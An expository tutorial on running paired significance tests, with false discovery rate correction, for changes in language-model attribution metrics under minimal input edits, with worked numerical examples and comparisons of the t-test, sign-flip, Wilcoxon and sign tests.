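# Paired significance tests for changes in model attributions under minimal input edits, with false discovery rate correction

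## What is measured and what is claimed

Interpretability research studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. In one common experiment, a researcher changes one thing about a sentence and compares a measurement of the model's inner workings on the two versions. After repeating this with a few hundred sentences, the researcher runs a paired significance test, which uses the differences within the pairs to judge whether the measurement shifts reliably. Researchers usually test several measurements, network layers, or kinds of change, and with so many tests some will look positive by luck. They therefore correct the results, often by limiting the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

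Papers then tend to conclude that the edit, such as changing active to passive voice, alters how the model processes a sentence. The statistics support only part of that conclusion.

### Attribution and interpretability metrics

An attribution is a score for how much one piece of the input, or one component inside the model, contributed to an output. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so each token in a text usually gets its own attribution. Suppose a classifier labels "The critic praised the film" as positive. An attribution method might give the verb most of the credit for that label, with these invented scores: 0.02 for "The", 0.08 for "critic", 0.70 for "praised", 0.02 for "the" and 0.18 for "film".

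Gradient-based methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each token's numerical representation. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used one such method in *Jacobian Scopes* to trace a LLaMA model's prediction of the word "liberal" to "Columbia" earlier in the text, and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Perturbation-based methods remove or mask a token and measure how the output changes. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) propose a score that takes the probability of the model's response given the full prompt, divides it by the response's probability when the token could have been anything, and takes the logarithm of the result. Attention-based methods use the weights with which the network mixes information between tokens. They take little compute, but Liu and colleagues point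 out that attention weights do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

A newer family of attribution methods produces graphs of internal features, which are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes include active features, input tokens and candidate outputs, and each edge shows the direct effect of one node on another.

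A paired test needs one number per input, but these methods produce many. Researchers therefore compute an interpretability metric, a single number that summarises an input's attributions or internal activations. For the invented sentence, it could be the share of attribution on the verb, 0.70. Another common choice measures how concentrated the scores are. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) divides each layer's score by the total, so that the shares p add up to 1, then computes the entropy −Σ p log₂ p and divides it by log₂ of the number of layers. The result is 1 when all layers have equal shares and 0 when one layer has the entire score. The paper uses this formula to summarise the effects of fine-tuning, but it also works on the layer scores for one sentence. A single number loses information about where the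 scores are, so moving the entire score from layer 3 to layer 20 would leave the entropy at 0.

A third kind of metric comes from graph theory. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Archaeology*, treats the tokens of a sentence as points in a graph, joined by attention weights, and computes the graph's algebraic connectivity, λ₂. This value is high when the tokens are well connected and low when they fall into separate clusters.

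### Minimal, structural and semantic edits

The original example is the input before the edit, and the modified example is the input after it. The paired difference is the metric on the modified example minus the metric on the original. If the verb's share in the invented sentence dropped from 0.70 to 0.61 after an edit, the paired difference would be −0.09.

A minimal edit is meant to change one property of the input and leave the rest as it was. Turning "The cats annoy Tim" into "The cats annoys Tim" changes only the agreement between subject and verb. A structural edit changes form or arrangement and is meant to keep the content, as when "The critic praised the film" becomes "The film was praised by the critic". A semantic edit is meant to change what the sentence says, as when the same sentence becomes "The critic did not praise the film". Neither of these last two edits is perfectly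 clean, because each also makes the sentence two words longer.

Linguists used minimal pairs long before language models existed. The words "let" and "lit", for example, differ in one sound and in meaning, which shows that English treats the two sounds as distinct. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the source of the sentence about the cats, applies the method to language models with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model succeeds on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and its words, BLiMP's templates produce pairs of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item.

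Later researchers used such pairs to study model activations. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts the activations for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one, so that whatever the sentences share should cancel. The cancellation can only be approximate, even where the words are identical, because changing one word affects how the network represents the words around it.

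Contrast sets test models on edits that change the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to test items from ten datasets. In one item, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career. Models did up to 25% worse on the altered items than on the original tests. The experts worked without a model in the loop to keep the edits from reflecting any particular model's quirks.

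Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, instead search for edits that flip a model's prediction. "Minimal" refers to the amount of text changed, measured as the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions divided by the length of the original. On average, the edits changed between 17% and 33% of the text, depending on the task. Such edits can explain a prediction, but they would be a poor basis for a paired test, because keeping only the edits that change the prediction determines the result in advance.

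### The null hypothesis and the p-value

The paired test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the average paired difference is zero across the whole population of sentences from which the pairs came. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed; an appendix to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same definition. The p-value is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which the test does not calculate.

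Researchers can sometimes simulate the null hypothesis directly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) measures how far a negation in the prompt shifts a model's preference between a positive and a negative answer. It also repeats the calculation with two arbitrary words in place of the answers, which shows roughly what shifts to expect when the answers have nothing to do with negation. Comparing the two sets of shifts, the authors conclude that models are sensitive to negation.

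By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. At this threshold, about one in twenty tests of a true null hypothesis will come out significant, and these results are called false positives. A study with four metrics, twelve layers and three kinds of edit has 144 tests, so about seven would come out significant even if none of the edits had any effect on average. The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, which picks a stricter cutoff from the sorted p-values.

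### Two earlier uses of significance tests

Significance tests were first used in interpretability for other purposes, with different null hypotheses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The classifier yields a direction in activation space that represents "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step in that direction raises the model's score for that class.

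Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random batches, and use a t-test to compare the resulting scores with 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless concept. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, in their case two.

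Each observation in this test is a training run, so a significant result means that the score does not depend on which random pictures the researcher drew. The test does not show whether other pictures of stripes would give the same result. More runs are also easy to add. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average as unimpressive as 0.52 would easily pass the test with 500 runs.

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2020, first posted in 2019), Burns, Thomason and Tansey treat interpretability as a multiple testing problem and control the FDR. They test which features of a single input mattered to the model's prediction. For each feature, such as a word, the null hypothesis is roughly that the model's output with the actual word is no more extreme than its output with plausible substitutes.

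The Interpretability Randomization Test of Burns and colleagues draws K substitutes for each word from a second model and runs the classifier on every version. The p-value is found by adding one to the number of substitutes that give a result at least as extreme as the original word, then dividing by K + 1. The BH procedure then corrects across the words. Because this requires many runs of the model, Burns and colleagues also offer the One-Shot Feature Test, which uses a single substitute per word (two if the effect could go either way). If a word does not matter, the difference between original and substitute is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. With a target FDR of 0.15, a cutoff that 40 words exceed is acceptable if no more than 5 words have negative differences of that size,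 because (1 + 5)/40 = 0.15. The formal guarantee requires the differences to be independent, which they seldom are for words in the same review. On 1,000 film reviews, the One-Shot Feature Test tested 95,518 words and selected about 4% of them, including "terrible" and "wonderful".

Burns and colleagues test which words mattered in a particular review, whereas the paired test checks whether one kind of edit shifts a metric on average over many inputs. They point out that almost any change to a neural network's input changes its output numerically, so a null hypothesis of no change at all is false before anyone collects data. The paired test has a milder version of this problem because its null hypothesis is an average shift of exactly zero, and with enough pairs even a trivial average shift becomes significant.

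### The steps in the claim

The sentence "passive voice changes how the model processes the input" packs together five claims:

1. The metric moved in the pairs that the researcher measured.
2. It moves on average in the population those pairs came from.
3. That result survives correction for all the tests in the study.
4. The property that the researcher meant to change caused the movement.
5. The model's computation changed.

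Simple arithmetic is enough to tell whether the metric changed in the measured pairs. A paired test with correction assesses whether the average change in the population differs from zero, and whether that result remains significant after correction. The test doesn't show why the metric changed or how the model computes its output, however small the p-value is.

Noël's study contains evidence for all five. Noël ran 12 models on active and passive versions of 200 sentences in each of ten languages. In Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, λ₂ for English fell from about 0.90 to 0.14 at layer 2, and the average change over layers 2 to 5 was −0.62. In the other nine languages, the average change stayed within 0.06 of zero. To generalize from these pairs to similar sentences, Noël used a paired permutation test, which does the same job as a paired t-test, and then applied the BH procedure. The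 permutation test shuffles the active and passive labels within pairs 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. With a shift this large, any weakness in the study is unlikely to be in the statistics.

The cause of the drop in λ₂ is harder to identify. Noël describes the passive as reassigning the roles of doer and receiver, inserting an auxiliary verb and re-anchoring the grammatical links between words. Every pair contains all three changes, so no test on the pairs can separate their effects. Noël matched the sentences for length in tokens and also tried other rearrangements. Moving an adverb to the front, or changing "gave the book to Ann" to "gave Ann the book", brought λ₂ to about 0.29. Much of the drop therefore seems to come with rearrangement in general, though questions with words like "what" and "who" raised λ₂ slightly. An edit that should not matter to the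 question being studied, such as a paraphrase, would give another comparison.

λ₂ summarizes attention weights, which may not reflect the model's computation. Shilpika and colleagues cite earlier work in which very different attention patterns led to similar predictions. Graphs of internal features may also misrepresent the computation. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs from a replacement model, which is easier to interpret than the original, and warn that it may use different mechanisms even where the outputs agree. They check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model and observing whether the effects match.

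Noël also added the average difference between active and passive activations back into layer 2. In Phi-3-mini, this restored 36% of the lost connectivity and cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 9.5%. In a Llama model, the same intervention restored only 1.3% of connectivity, yet perplexity fell by 26.8%. Noël interprets this as repair in Phi-3-mini and a separate kind of boost in the Llama model. A simpler reading is that the intervention's benefit does not depend much on connectivity. If so, a large and highly significant change in λ₂ may be a poor indicator of how well the model handles the sentence.

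## Choosing the edits and the metric

The choices of edits and metric, made before any test, are among the most important in a paired study. An edit can change more than the intended property, and some metrics shift just because a sentence gets longer.

### Side effects of an edit

Swapping one word for another can also change the number of tokens, the word's frequency in the training data, the position of everything after it and how natural the sentence sounds. Names are a well-studied case because researchers often swap them to look for bias. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example that a model may read "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two. Among 7,469 fairly common first names, 49.8% of those associated with men were a single token for at least one of 12 tokenizers, against 25.7% of those associated with women. Replacing men's names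 with women's will therefore often add tokens. The names have to be matched on token count as well as on frequency and number of letters, since a large gap remained after Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for the last two.

*Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that models treated names from different demographic groups differently even after controlling for token count, and that token count also affected how they treated names within the same group.

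Edits that look trivial to a reader can have similar side effects. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making small text edits, lists regional spellings, capital letters and missing apostrophes among the changes that alter tokenization. Splitting the same text into tokens differently, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does, can isolate this effect, whereas a typo changes both the text and its tokens.

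Some edits combine several changes that a researcher can separate. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, uses a main edit that changes both the patient's gender and first name. It also includes a version that changes only the gender, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into a male patient with the same name, and one that changes only the name, from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". Not every edit can be separated this way, as Noël's passive sentences showed.

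Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every edit to a prompt is a "compound treatment", a term from causal inference for an intervention that bundles the variable of interest with other changes. When they paraphrased medical cases without meaning to change the content, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of rewritten tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Edits of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

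*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how an edit's side effects can complicate a study. It added one word to the end of 900 questions, ran paired t-tests on accuracy and then compared attribution graphs. The words ranged from polite to highly toxic, with random words such as "banana" as a control. Highly toxic words cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, from 24.4% to 15.6%, but random words cut it to 15.7%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, random words lowered accuracy slightly more than highly toxic ones. Much of the effect may therefore come from adding an irrelevant word, whatever its tone. The models also had to answer in one token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

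### Unnatural inputs

An edit can also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's response may then reflect the strangeness of the input more than the property under study. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often edits produce such text. They used six attribution methods to find the most important tokens in sentences from film reviews, then changed those tokens in several ways, including replacing them with fluent text from a second language model. They counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if the model under study assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences.

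| Change to the important tokens | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned Gemma-2b | Out of distribution, Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent replacement | 0.7–10.9% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Erasing | 19.9–83.8% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Hiding from the attention mechanism | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Token for an unknown word | 97.3–100% | 0.6–3.4% |

The ranges cover the six attribution methods. Each figure averages over changes to between 10% and 50% of the tokens, so masking a single word in a long sentence would probably do less harm. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the low figures for the fine-tuned model as resilience to corrupted input. The figures alone don't establish this, because fine-tuning can make a model's probabilities less reliable for detecting odd text. But the type of replacement also affected their ranking of the attribution methods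 much less in the fine-tuned model, which supports their interpretation.

Shilpika and colleagues note that deleting tokens can shift the input distribution, and that many implementations instead replace them with placeholders to keep the length or tokenization stable. For the instruction-tuned Gemma model, however, placeholders were worse than deletion. A good edit needs to preserve both length and fluency, and placeholders preserve only length.

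A model can assign low probability even to correct, fluent text. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) demonstrated this in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* by testing hypotheses they knew to be implausible, including that English–German translation models overuse the vague noun "Ding" ("thing") and that they put nouns in the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. Both errors are very rare in the models' actual translations.

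For each hypothesis, Vamvas and Sennrich paired correct German sentences with versions containing the error and checked which version the model scored as more probable. When the correct sentences were human translations, a small model trained on a larger model's output scored the wrong genitive higher in 8.8% of pairs. With machine translations, this fell to 0.4%. For "Ding", the same change lowered the rate from 5.3% to 1.3%. One human translation used the unusual noun "Personalie" for an appointment, and the model scored the sentence higher when "Ding" replaced it, even though the result was ungrammatical.

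Machine translations often lack difficult constructions, and only 635 of the 3,404 genitive pairs remained, so part of that improvement may come from easier examples. However, false positives also fell for the "Ding" pairs, whose number hardly changed. Vamvas and Sennrich measured probabilities, not attributions, but attributions computed on the same unlikely sentences could mislead in the same way. If a study is about a model's ordinary behaviour, its original examples should be text to which the model assigns high probability. Human-written pairs remain useful for testing how a model performs on unusual input.

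### Matching tokens and normalising

When an edit adds or removes tokens, the two inputs in a pair no longer align token by token. The usual solution is to sum the token scores within each word, then match words across the pair by their role in the sentence instead of their position. Words without a counterpart need a separate rule.

In the invented example from the previous section, "The critic praised the film" had 0.70 of its attribution on the verb. Suppose the passive version, "The film was praised by the critic", has these invented scores: 0.61 for "praised", 0.15 for "film", 0.08 for "critic", 0.07 for "was", 0.05 for "by" and 0.02 for each "the". The verb's share has fallen by 0.09, but "was" and "by", which have no counterpart in the original, together account for 0.12. Among the five matched words, the verb's share is 0.61/0.88, or about 0.69, so it has hardly changed.

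Both figures are correct. The first describes the whole sentence, and the second describes how the remaining attribution is split among the matched words. A researcher who wants to know whether the passive makes the verb less important relative to the critic and the film needs the second.

Dividing attributions by their total, so that they sum to one, makes sentences with different overall scores comparable, but it discards the total. If every score doubled after an edit, the shares would stay the same. When one word's share rises, the combined share of the other words must fall, even if their raw scores don't change. A test on the verb's share and another on the share of all other words would therefore be the same test with the sign reversed.

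Many methods give negative scores to words that count against an output, and these can nearly cancel the positive scores. Scores of 3.0 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so dividing by the sum gives "shares" of 30 and −29. Taking absolute values first avoids this but makes evidence for the output look the same as evidence against it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh divide some of their scores by the length of the score vector (the square root of the sum of squares), which keeps the signs and is stable when positive and negative scores cancel.

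Entropy, the measure of how widely attribution is spread, depends on length because its maximum is log n for n tokens. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) applies this to attention, where a token at position i can spread its attention over i tokens, so its entropy is at most log i. In the invented example, the passive raises the entropy from 1.32 to 1.85 bits. Dividing each value by the maximum for its length narrows the gap to 0.57 versus 0.66. Among the matched words alone, the entropy rises only from 1.32 to 1.36 bits.

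Dividing by the maximum can even create a difference. In one of the models in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, most attention heads (which each compute a set of attention weights) had roughly the same entropy at every position. Dividing that entropy by a maximum that grows with position would make attention look increasingly concentrated.

It is safer to hold the context fixed where possible, or to check several versions of the metric. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compares attention entropy in short and long inputs by adding text only at the beginning, so the last 16 tokens, where it measures entropy, are the same at every length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares tokens with concentrated attention to tokens with diffuse attention, and repeats its analysis with normalised entropy, with only the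 first 512 tokens of the response, and with only the 256 largest weights. Differences in how far back the tokens attended became weaker in the two restricted versions, which suggests that length and position had contributed to those differences. The difference in how many positions the tokens drew on remained in every version.

The overlap between the k highest-scoring words in each version has a similar weakness. If the scores were random, the two versions would share on average k/n of their top words, where n is the number of words in the modified example. For the top three words, that is 43% in a seven-word sentence and 10% in a thirty-word one. Averages from short and long sentences therefore can't be compared without adjusting for chance.

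### Explaining the same output

An attribution explains a particular output. If the model predicts "good" for the original example and "bad" for the modified one, and the researcher explains each prediction, the first set of scores measures how much each word contributed to "good" and the second how much each contributed to "bad". The two sets could differ a great deal even if the model used every word in the same way.

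In *SyntaxShap*, for example, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) explained the next word predicted by Mistral 7B, a language model, for 267 pairs of sentences with and without a negation. The model predicted the same next word for both sentences in only 90 pairs, such as "A mom is a" and "A mom is not a", which it continued with "super". In the other 177 pairs, about two thirds, the two explanations were for different words.

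Amara and colleagues handled this by separating the two groups. They left out the negation words to get lists of equal length, ranked the remaining words by attribution and measured how similar the rankings were within each pair. They were evaluating attribution methods and expected a good one to give more similar rankings when the prediction stayed the same. Their own method showed this difference more clearly than the alternatives. A paired test on all 267 pairs would have mixed the expected effect of a changed prediction with any effect of negation on how the model uses the other words.

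The simplest remedy is to choose one output and explain it in both members of the pair. For the sentences about the mother, that could be the log-probability of "super", whether or not it is the model's first choice. Shilpika and colleagues also compute attributions for a fixed response. One can also explain the difference between two fixed words, such as the score for "good" minus the score for "bad". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use such contrasts but choose the two words separately for each input, whereas a paired study would have to keep them the same across the edit. If a fixed output becomes very unlikely after the edit, its explanation may matter little for what the model does.

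A model can also process an edited input differently without changing its prediction. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) discuss metrics that test whether similar inputs get similar explanations, but compare only inputs with the same predicted class. They show that a network can assign two such inputs to the same class while representing them very differently internally. They think an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. A change in attribution after an edit may therefore correctly reflect a change in how the model processes the input.

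### Distances and signed metrics

The most serious error in choosing a metric is to test a distance against zero. Two such distances are the sum of the absolute changes in attribution over all the matched words and one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores. A distance is zero if the scores are the same and positive otherwise, so changes in different pairs can't cancel out, and the average exceeds zero if even one pair changes. With enough pairs, a t-test against zero is bound to be significant.

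Suppose an edit changes the verb's share of attribution in six pairs by +0.04, −0.03, +0.02, −0.04, +0.03 and −0.02. The average is zero, which gives no sign that the edit moves attribution towards the verb or away from it. If the researcher drops the signs, the average becomes 0.03 and a t-test against zero gives a p-value of about 0.0004, but this shows only that the shares changed.

Neuroscientists have met a version of this problem. They often train a classifier to tell from a person's brain activity which of two tasks the person was doing, then use a t-test to compare the classifier's accuracies for several people with the 50% expected from guessing. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, point out that the true accuracy for any person cannot be below 50%, because the amount of information brain activity contains about the task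 cannot be negative. The true average can therefore be 50% only if the true accuracy is 50% for everyone. A significant result implies that some people show an effect, but not that the effect is typical. A difference in the level of brain activity doesn't have this flaw, because it can be positive in one person and negative in another.

The problem is worse for distances between attributions because a measured distance cannot fall below zero. A measured accuracy can fall below 50% by chance, so the neuroscientists' test can at least fail to find an effect.

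Random variation inflates distances further. Attribution methods that rely on random sampling give slightly different scores each time they run on the same input. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) therefore compares the distributions of scores over repeated runs. Neuroscientists correct for such noise with the cross-validated distance, which calculates the difference between two patterns twice, from independent parts of the data, and multiplies the results. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* explains that noise in one part is unrelated to noise in the other, so the estimates fall evenly on both sides of zero when the true distance is zero. This would remove the sampling noise from attributions, but the true distance would still be positive if the edit changed the scores even slightly.

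A signed metric, such as the change in the verb's share or in entropy, can average to zero, so a test against zero can come out non-significant. Its sign also gives the direction of the change. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses and asked a model for the person's profession. The distance between the answer probabilities before and after the swap was only 0.005 larger than for a paraphrase, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to interpret. On their signed measure, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

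With a signed metric, the edits must all point the same way. Yang and colleagues coded one direction of gender swap as +1 and the other as −1, because in a plain average the changes from male-to-female swaps would have cancelled those from female-to-male swaps. A signed metric can also miss large effects that differ from sentence to sentence. A distance captures these, provided the researcher first subtracts the distance that a harmless edit causes.

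### Fixing the choices in advance

These decisions allow many defensible combinations. For attention alone, *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) tried several measures of change because it was not clear from theory which was right. Trying several is reasonable in exploratory work, but if a researcher tries four independent metrics on an edit with no effect and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. A later correction can account for the other three only if the researcher reports them.

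A one-sided test checks for a change in only one direction, so weaker evidence is enough to reach significance. That direction also needs to be chosen before seeing the data, because choosing it afterward would double the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. Yang and colleagues used a one-sided test for the biographies because earlier research had linked men with higher-status professions.

Researchers who don't know in advance which layer or metric will be informative can use part of their data to choose. Nayeem and Rafiei split 200 pairs of names in half. They used the first half to choose the layer and construct their metric, and scored the second half only after fixing the layer and metric.

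Exclusions should depend on the inputs, not on the results. *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, had no modified version of 22 patient descriptions and excluded them from every paired analysis. Dropping pairs on which the prediction flipped is riskier, because a flip is itself an effect of the edit. Suppose the prediction flips in the six invented pairs whenever the verb's share falls by at least 0.03. Dropping the two flipped pairs raises the average change from zero to about +0.02, so the edit now seems to move attribution towards the verb.

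Deciding on this rule in advance prevents the researcher from choosing the version with the better result, but the bias remains. The conclusion would apply only to sentences whose prediction stays the same after the edit, which would be a third of the sentences in the study by Amara and colleagues. For most studies, it is better to keep every pair, explain the same output in both members, and separately report the results for pairs whose prediction did not change, along with the number of such pairs.

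## Running the paired test

Once a researcher has chosen the edits and the metric, each pair of sentences yields one number, the paired difference. Suppose the researcher changes eight sentences from active to passive voice and measures the percentage of attribution on the active sentence's subject noun in both versions. In "The critic praised the film", that noun is "critic".

The invented paired differences are 4, 1, 6, −2, 5, 3, 0 and 7 percentage points. A positive number means the noun had a larger share of the attribution in the passive version. The 0 could come from the sentence about the critic, where "critic" had 8% in both versions.

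### The paired t-test

The paired t-test compares the average difference with the amount by which such averages vary by chance. It takes four steps, where d_i is the difference for pair i and n is the number of pairs:

1. The mean difference is Σd_i/n = 24/8 = 3 points.
2. The standard deviation of the differences is s = √(Σ(d_i − mean)²/(n − 1)) = √(68/7) = 3.12 points.
3. The standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary from one sample of eight sentences to another, is s/√n = 1.10 points.
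4. The test statistic is t = mean/(s/√n) = 2.72.

The sum in step 2 has n − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom. Deviations from a sample's mean add up to zero, so any seven of them determine the eighth. The degrees of freedom also set the threshold for t. With only eight pairs, s is a rough estimate, and t must exceed 2.36 to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to about 1.96 with several hundred pairs.

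For the invented data, the p-value is about 0.030. The 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 2.36 × 1.10, or 0.4 to 5.6 points. It contains every value of the true average that the test would not reject at the 5% level. Some papers instead report an F statistic from a repeated-measures analysis of variance. With two versions of each sentence, F equals t squared (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), which is 7.41 here.

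Lakens (2013) notes in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that the paired t-test is mathematically identical to testing whether the differences average zero. The test therefore assumes only that the differences are independent of each other and roughly normal, whatever the distribution of the percentages themselves.

### When pairing helps

Let X be the metric on the modified example and Y the metric on the original. The variance of their difference is

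Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

A noun usually has a larger share of the attribution in a five-word sentence than in a thirty-word one, whether the sentence is active or passive. The shares in the two versions therefore have positive covariance, and subtracting one from the other removes the variation they have in common.

Suppose the percentages vary across the eight sentences with a standard deviation of 10 points in each version. The two variances add up to 200, but the differences have a variance of only 9.7, so the correlation between versions must be about 0.95. An ordinary two-sample t-test comparing the eight active sentences with the eight passive ones would ignore the pairing, and its standard error would be 5 points instead of 1.10. The same average change of 3 points would give t = 0.6 and p ≈ 0.56.

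The gain from pairing is smaller when the correlation is weaker. Lakens analyses invented ratings of two films by ten viewers who each rate both, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of ratings. The paired test gives t = 4.74, while treating the same numbers as ratings from twenty different people gives t = 2.52.

If the two versions were uncorrelated, pairing would leave the standard error unchanged but reduce the degrees of freedom, from 14 to 7 in the example. If they were negatively correlated, the differences would vary more than the two-sample test assumes, so that test would produce too many false positives. A negative correlation could arise if an edit tended to turn high shares into low ones and vice versa. The paired test remains valid in each case because it uses the observed spread of the differences.

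Error bars can mislead for the same reason. With a standard deviation of 10, separate 95% intervals for the active and passive averages would each extend about 8.4 points either way and overlap heavily, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates its intervals from the paired differences. It edits one attribute of an object in an image and measures how a model's answer changes. It uses only cases in which every required measurement is valid, and reports how many there are for each estimate.

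### Sign-flip, Wilcoxon and sign tests

Other paired tests, such as the sign-flip test, do not assume normality. If the passive made no difference to the metric, the labels "active" and "passive" would be interchangeable within each pair, and each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researcher therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how many combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Noël's permutation test was a sign-flip test that used random shuffles, because 200 pairs have too many combinations to list.

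Reversing the sign of 0 changes nothing, so the invented data have 2⁷ = 128 distinct sign combinations. The sizes of the differences add up to 28, and their actual total is 24 because only the 2 is negative. The total is 24 or more only when the sizes of the negative differences add up to at most 2, which happens in three ways: none is negative, only the 1 is, or only the 2 is. Three mirror-image combinations give −24 or less, so the p-value is 6/128, or 0.047.

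According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, the sign-flip test requires the differences to be independent and symmetrically distributed around zero under the null hypothesis, but they need not be normally distributed. If pairs are dependent, for example because they were built from the same template, both this test and the t-test can produce too many false positives. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes this problem for cross-validation results.

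With n pairs, the test cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 2/2ⁿ. For five pairs, that limit is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 random shuffles, the smallest p-value is about 0.0001, which may not be small enough to remain significant after correction for a very large number of tests.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. The researcher drops any zeros, ranks the remaining differences from smallest to largest regardless of sign, and compares the sum of the ranks for the positive differences with the sum for the negative ones. In the invented data, the sizes are 1 to 7, so they equal their ranks and the p-value is again 0.047. The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. Six of the seven non-zero differences are positive, and the chance of at least six heads in seven coin tosses is 8/128.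 Doubling this to allow for either direction gives a p-value of 0.125.

These tests also have different null hypotheses. The t-test is a test of whether the mean difference is zero. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) describes the Wilcoxon test as a test of whether the median difference is zero. This description is common but correct only if the differences are distributed symmetrically. The sign test is a test of the median that doesn't require symmetry.

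Suppose an edit raises the noun's share by 1 point in 90 sentences and lowers it by 9 points in another 10. The average change is zero, so the t statistic is also zero, but the Wilcoxon and sign tests both give p-values far below 0.001. These two tests correctly detect that the share rose in most sentences, but a researcher who used them to claim that average attribution had increased would be wrong.

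Dropping zero differences can exclude a lot of data from the test. If the attribution stayed the same in 90 sentences and rose in 10, the Wilcoxon test would use only those 10 and return a p-value of 0.002. A paper that uses this test should therefore report how many differences were zero.

### Heavy-tailed attribution scores

A few tokens or components often carry much of the attribution. *TAME* (2026), which studies misbehaviour that emerges after fine-tuning, scored 409,330 tokens for a Llama model and found that 1% of them carried 9.6% of the total attribution and 10% carried half. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the middle half of the scores for a model's components lay within 0.0003 of zero in one analysis, while the largest were around 1.2.

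These figures describe scores, not paired differences, but a metric computed from such scores can easily have the same pattern. If an edit affects a high-scoring token in only a few sentences, those sentences will shift much more than the rest. Raw scores are most prone to this, because a percentage can't change by more than 100 points.

The table shows how the tests respond when one of the invented differences becomes extreme.

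| | Original data | 7 becomes 70 | −2 becomes −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 3.0 | 10.9 | 0.75 |
| p, paired t-test | 0.030 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| p, sign-flip test | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.91 |
| p, Wilcoxon test | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.30 |
| p, sign test | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Changing 7 to 70 more than triples the average, but the t-test is no longer significant because the standard deviation grows by a larger factor, from 3.12 to 24. If that one difference kept growing, t would approach 1, so a single huge change cannot make the result significant by itself.

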